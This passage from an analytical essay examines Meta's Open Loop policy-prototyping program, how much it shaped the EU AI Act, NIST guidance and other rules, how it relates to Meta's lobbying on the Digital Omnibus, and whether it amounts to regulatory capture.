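The second report, from November 2024, covered NIST's Generative AI Profile, which applies the general framework to generative AI. Participants wanted NIST to define who is responsible for what along the AI value chain, the series of companies between a model's developer and its users. Suppose a retailer rents a language model from its developer, a contractor turns it into a customer-service chatbot, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice about a product. The developer, the contractor and the retailer could each have assumed that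 another had tested for this. Participants in the European test of the AI Act had run into the same difficulty with the roles of provider and user.

They also wanted flexible international standards that let each company decide what to do based on how it used generative AI. The two requests are compatible only up to a point. NIST could make the contractor responsible for testing the chatbot and let it choose the method. But if the contractor could also decide that no test was necessary, making it responsible would do little to ensure that the chatbot was tested.

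Open Loop describes the profile as "draft guidance" in its summary, but NIST had issued the final version in July 2024, four months before the report. In July 2025 the Trump administration directed NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the underlying framework. The revision affects a subject the 40 companies had worked on, because misinformation is one of the main dangers of synthetic content.

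### India and the UK

In Open Loop's first program in India, twelve companies tested a framework for consulting people whom an AI system affects. Open Loop recommended guidance that covers the whole life of a system, from design to use, and fits in with existing standards for managing AI risk. It also proposed innovation funds and other rewards for companies that consult people, and suggested that governments set an example in their own AI projects.

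Open Loop wanted the guidance to be voluntary so that it could account for differences between industries and uses. A binding rule could do this too, for example by requiring consultation only for systems that make decisions about jobs or medical care. Companies would have had to pay for the consultations, so it is unsurprising that a program built around their feedback opposed making them mandatory.

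The second Indian program, on anonymizing data, has no published results. When it began in July 2025, the detailed rules under India's data protection act were still a draft. The government issued the final rules on 13 November 2025, as Nadkarni reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2025). The program's results can no longer influence the first version of the rules, but practical guidance could still be useful.

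The British program did produce a report. The program was meant to test the Competition and Markets Authority's six principles for foundation models, the large AI models that other companies build their products on. ITPro's *UK competition watchdog says it has "very real concerns" over big tech AI dominance* lists the principles, which cover access to key inputs, diversity of models, choice for customers, fair dealing, transparency and accountability.

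Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) reports that UK organizations were unsure how the various regulations interacted, which made it harder for them to understand and adopt foundation models. They also had difficulty getting computing power, data and skilled staff.

The competition authority's *Update Paper* of April 2024 includes official figures showing that about 15 percent of UK businesses were using AI, compared with 46 percent of those with at least 250 employees. This gap suggests that resources affect whether a business uses AI. Confusion about the law is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because large and small companies face many of the same regulations, although large companies can better afford lawyers to explain them. Open Loop's two findings are about obstacles to using AI and don't show whether the six principles would make the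 market more competitive.

### The demand for practical guidance

Participants on different continents asked for help putting rules into practice. In Singapore they wanted benchmarks and examples, and in Europe they wanted templates and measures. These two results are the most convincing because the texts were so different. Participants in Singapore read voluntary advice in plain language, while those in Europe read draft legislation. Both groups generally understood the text but were less sure how to carry it out.

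Open Loop's method also makes this result likely. Companies lose nothing by asking for more guidance, but they could lose a lot by asking for inspections or fines. People affected by AI systems might have put inspections or fines first, but none of the programs tested a rule mainly on those people.

Companies also wanted freedom to decide how to comply. Open Loop recommended flexible standards in the United States, voluntary guidance in India, and case-by-case assessment of privacy risks in Brazil and Uruguay. A regulator could combine this freedom with practical help by setting a broad duty, publishing examples of how to meet it, and allowing other equally effective methods. It would then need a way to check that those methods were as effective. Companies could use the benchmarks that participants requested in Singapore to measure their progress, and regulators could use them to show that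 a company had fallen short.

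## Has Open Loop changed any rules, and does it serve Meta's lobbying?

On the page about its AI Act program, Open Loop says that legislators incorporated "many of the key recommendations" into the 2024 Act, and it mentions clearer definitions, guidance on implementation, risk-based obligations, and sandboxes. But the Commission's 2021 draft, which Open Loop was testing, already included sandboxes and stricter rules for riskier systems, which weakens Open Loop's claim that it helped shape the Act.

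A law can match a recommendation without having changed because of it. The evidence of influence would be stronger if a legislator had credited the test or if nobody else had proposed the change, but Open Loop's page doesn't show either.

### Three changes to the AI Act

The final wording on data quality matches what Open Loop recommended. Article 10 requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". But the softer wording came from the European Parliament, as Andrade and Zarra acknowledged. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, also used the same phrase in its December 2022 negotiating position, so the wording would very probably have survived without Open Loop.

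Article 3 of the final Act renames the draft's "user" a "deployer", a term the Commission had already used in its 2020 White Paper, but defines it in almost the same words. Open Loop proposed an alternative set of roles in April 2023, but legislators kept the old structure. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* still lists providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

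Legislators did respond to the complaint behind that proposal, which was that responsibility becomes unclear when several companies build a system together. Under Article 25, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical help it will give. Parliament adopted a similar clause in June 2023, after Open Loop had published its report on roles, so the report could have influenced it. But Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, had made much the same complaint for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, before the test began. Article 25 also exempts the makers of free, open-source tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, from signing these agreements. The exemption suits Meta, though many other open-source developers wanted it too.

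The rules on sandboxes changed the most. The draft let member states set up sandboxes, while Article 57 requires them to and adds the protection from fines that participants in the 2022 forum had wanted. But the Council's position of December 2022 already included that protection, four months before Open Loop published its report on sandboxes, and in 2023 Parliament proposed making sandboxes compulsory. The report's main recommendations, such as setting clear goals, are so general that almost any sandbox law would seem to follow them.

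Another match, which Open Loop does not list there, comes from its first European test. In April 2021, three months after the ADIA report, the Commission proposed letting the providers of most high-risk systems assess their own systems, as Facebook had wanted. But other companies had asked for the same thing, and the Commission had been working on the draft since 2020. The Commission also kept a fixed list of high-risk uses, which the ADIA report had advised against.

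There is even less evidence of influence elsewhere. IMDA acknowledges on its website its policy prototyping with Facebook, but the current edition of the Singapore framework dates from January 2020, three months before Open Loop began testing it. In the United States, Open Loop hoped that its feedback would "inform future iterations" of NIST's framework. The Trump administration later ordered revisions, but these were not among the requests that Open Loop reported.

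Open Loop can most defensibly claim that it gave legislators practical examples to support changes they were already considering. An amendment is easier to defend in a negotiation when someone can explain what went wrong without it. But this is a much smaller achievement than the one Open Loop claims on its website.

### Meta's own campaign

Meta also lobbies on AI directly. It declares an annual EU lobbying budget of at least €10 million, more than any other company and 135 percent more than in 2020, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). Amazon is second among technology companies, with €9 million. LobbyControl campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, but its figures come from the companies' own declarations.

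The EU lobbying figures are also imprecise. *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that LobbyControl and its partner, Corporate Europe Observatory, believe the total for all industries is an underestimate. Yet LobbyControl also found at least 16 entries in the EU register that looked implausibly high. In Washington, Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These sums cover every subject Meta lobbies on. In Brussels, the technology industry lobbied on AI more than on any other subject in the first half of 2025, according to the two groups' count, reported in *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (MLex, 2025).

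Meta's most public fight over the AI Act concerned general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help the makers of these models comply with the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

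Meta has also argued that complex rules endanger open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this case to European regulators in *The Economist* in 2024. *Unmasking Big Tech's AI Policy Playbook*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, calls his version of open-source AI "distorted" and argues that it obscures how power is concentrating in a few companies. Both sides have a point, because a startup saves money by downloading a free model, and Meta gains when thousands of startups build on its technology.

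Open Loop has not tested the rules at the center of these disputes. The Act's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and none of the later programs tested the code of practice. Open Loop therefore gave Meta little evidence for its biggest complaints about the Act. It did support a broader message Meta has promoted since 2020, that rules should be flexible and leave companies to assess their own risks.

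### The 2025 workshops

Open Loop came closer to Meta's lobbying in 2025 with the Sprints, its workshops on simplifying EU digital law. They took place in Copenhagen, Brussels, Munich, Paris, Warsaw and The Hague, and focused on overlaps between the AI Act, the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, which governs cookies. For example, a company may need data on ethnicity to find out whether its hiring software discriminates, but the GDPR restricts the use of that data, and the AI Act permits it only under strict conditions.

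The more than 120 participants described problems from their own work, grouped them into patterns and suggested solutions ranging from technical fixes to long-term reforms. According to Open Loop, they spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets others repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. This makes people more candid, but readers cannot tell whether a complaint came from a hospital's software supplier or one of Meta's business partners.

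Open Loop summarized the results as a "Regulatory Iceberg" with three layers: conflicts between laws, fragmented institutions, and a regulatory culture that inhibits innovation. It called the Commission's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, necessary but insufficient. It argued that Europe should replace "zero-risk" enforcement with a culture in which regulators learn as they go.

Open Loop's Sprints did not test any rules. Open Loop describes them as workshops and their findings as "qualitative insights". The findings are useful as a list of what frustrated the participants, but they cannot show that enforcement in Europe is "zero-risk". That description also fits poorly with a system in which most providers of high-risk AI check their own compliance.

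Meta was making a similar argument under its own name. In a paper for the Irish presidency of the Council, quoted by LobbyControl, Meta wrote that the Omnibus "falls significantly short" and called for a "complete overhaul of Europe's digital rulebook". Meta also asked for a pause in implementing digital laws, but Open Loop's workshop summary does not include that request. An official who read both documents might think that 120 experts had reached Meta's position independently, although Meta had convened them.

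#### Where the Omnibus stands

The Omnibus consists of two proposals, and only the one on AI has become law. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It mainly delays the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by safety law until August 2028 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

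The other proposal, on data, privacy and cybersecurity, is not yet final. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament had not yet agreed its own, which it must do before the two can negotiate a final text (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026).

Meta has a lot at stake in this half. The Commission wants to confirm that companies may develop AI with personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", which does not require people's consent. Meta already relies on this basis to train its models on public posts by European adults. The Commission also proposed that data should no longer count as personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the people in it, but the Council rejected this change. Open Loop had recommended a related but stricter standard in Brazil and Uruguay, under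 which data would count as personal if anyone likely to obtain it could identify the people in it.

The workshop report came out too late to shape the Commission's original proposal, but the Commission still got plenty of advice from companies. LobbyControl counted 138 attendees at five workshops that the Commission held while preparing the package. Of these, 114 represented companies and nine represented civil society organizations.

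### Is this regulatory capture?

Criticism that names Open Loop is hard to find. Researchers have written much more about corporate influence on AI policy in general. Their work shows how a program like Open Loop could do harm, but not that Open Loop has done any.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shifts regulation towards its private interests and away from the public's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. They consider some industry participation inevitable and even desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have.

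Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, and in nine they named information management. Both terms fit Open Loop, since Meta decides which rules to test and supplies policymakers with the results. But most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

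Nobody has shown that Open Loop has captured anything by this definition. The change to Article 10 made the law more workable, and it came from Parliament. Critics of the Omnibus see its delays as contrary to the public interest, but no evidence links them to Open Loop.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much harsher view of the industry in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They analyzed 100 news articles and found 249 instances of the mechanisms they associate with capture, such as lobbying and contentious interpretations of the law. These most often appeared alongside arguments that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest demands lighter rules. They call capture an emergency, but say their study does not measure how much of it occurs.

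Open Loop uses the first two arguments. Andrade and Zarra warned of "an excess of red tape" in the AI Act, and the workshop report blamed regulatory culture for holding back innovation. An argument that suits a company can still be right, and participants in the AI Act test had good reason to call error-free data unrealistic. But Open Loop's evidence concerns flaws in particular articles and doesn't support its verdict on how Europe regulates technology.

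### Objections and replies

Even if Open Loop has not led to regulatory capture, readers have reason to be wary of tests paid for by a company with an interest in the results. Meta decides which rules to test, and its staff and contractors recruit the companies and write most of the questions. Open Loop's defenders can reply that public bodies wrote or helped write some of the texts it tested, including the draft AI Act. Open Loop also published the full reports of its main tests, including the tests' limits, so readers can see where its summaries sometimes overstate the findings.

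Publishing the results of Open Loop's tests does not make up for the tests Meta never ran. No Open Loop program has tested a ban on targeted advertising or a duty to change how Instagram recommends videos to teenagers. A regulator that wanted to know whether such rules were feasible would have to find another organizer.

The people whom AI affects have also had little say. In the data half of the Omnibus, for example, the Commission proposed letting companies refuse or charge for abusive requests from people to see the data held on them. Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used requests to see their data to defend their rights as workers, and reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that predicts the proposal will weaken employees' data rights. A workshop of business leaders, lawyers and developers could easily miss this risk to workers, because to a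 company's lawyer the proposal removes a nuisance.

*Open Loop*, by the Indian university center CeRAI, repeats the program's description of itself as a broad consortium. Academics and civil society groups have taken part, including LGBT Tech in the United States and The Dialogue in India. These groups can raise problems that companies overlook, but consulting them doesn't replace asking a rejected loan applicant whether an explanation made sense. Even the Indian program on consulting affected people tested its framework on companies.

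Open Loop also features startups prominently. Facebook's launch announcement included praise from them, and Andrade and Zarra wrote that startups in particular should be heard. A firm with ten employees may well struggle with paperwork that Meta could hand to its legal department. But if legislators respond by relaxing a rule for everyone, Meta benefits too, even though it doesn't face the same difficulty. They could instead limit the relief to smaller companies, as the new AI law does by extending certain concessions to firms with fewer than 750 staff.

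In 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter, "EU needs AI", supposedly on behalf of European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, received its money or had a close partnership with it. Open Loop is more transparent about its sponsor, and its results did not always suit a company that wanted lighter rules. Its generally favorable verdict on the draft AI Act deserves more trust than its complaints, because Meta had less to gain from publishing that verdict.

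Regulators lend the program credibility. An Estonian ministry's name on a report suggests that someone other than Meta stands behind it. Regulators could argue that they benefit too, because they learn early which requirements companies misunderstand. Whether they also act as a check on Meta depends on their role. Singapore's regulators co-wrote the prototype, so they could have insisted on changes. Brazil's regulator only observed, so its presence is weak evidence that the questions were fair.
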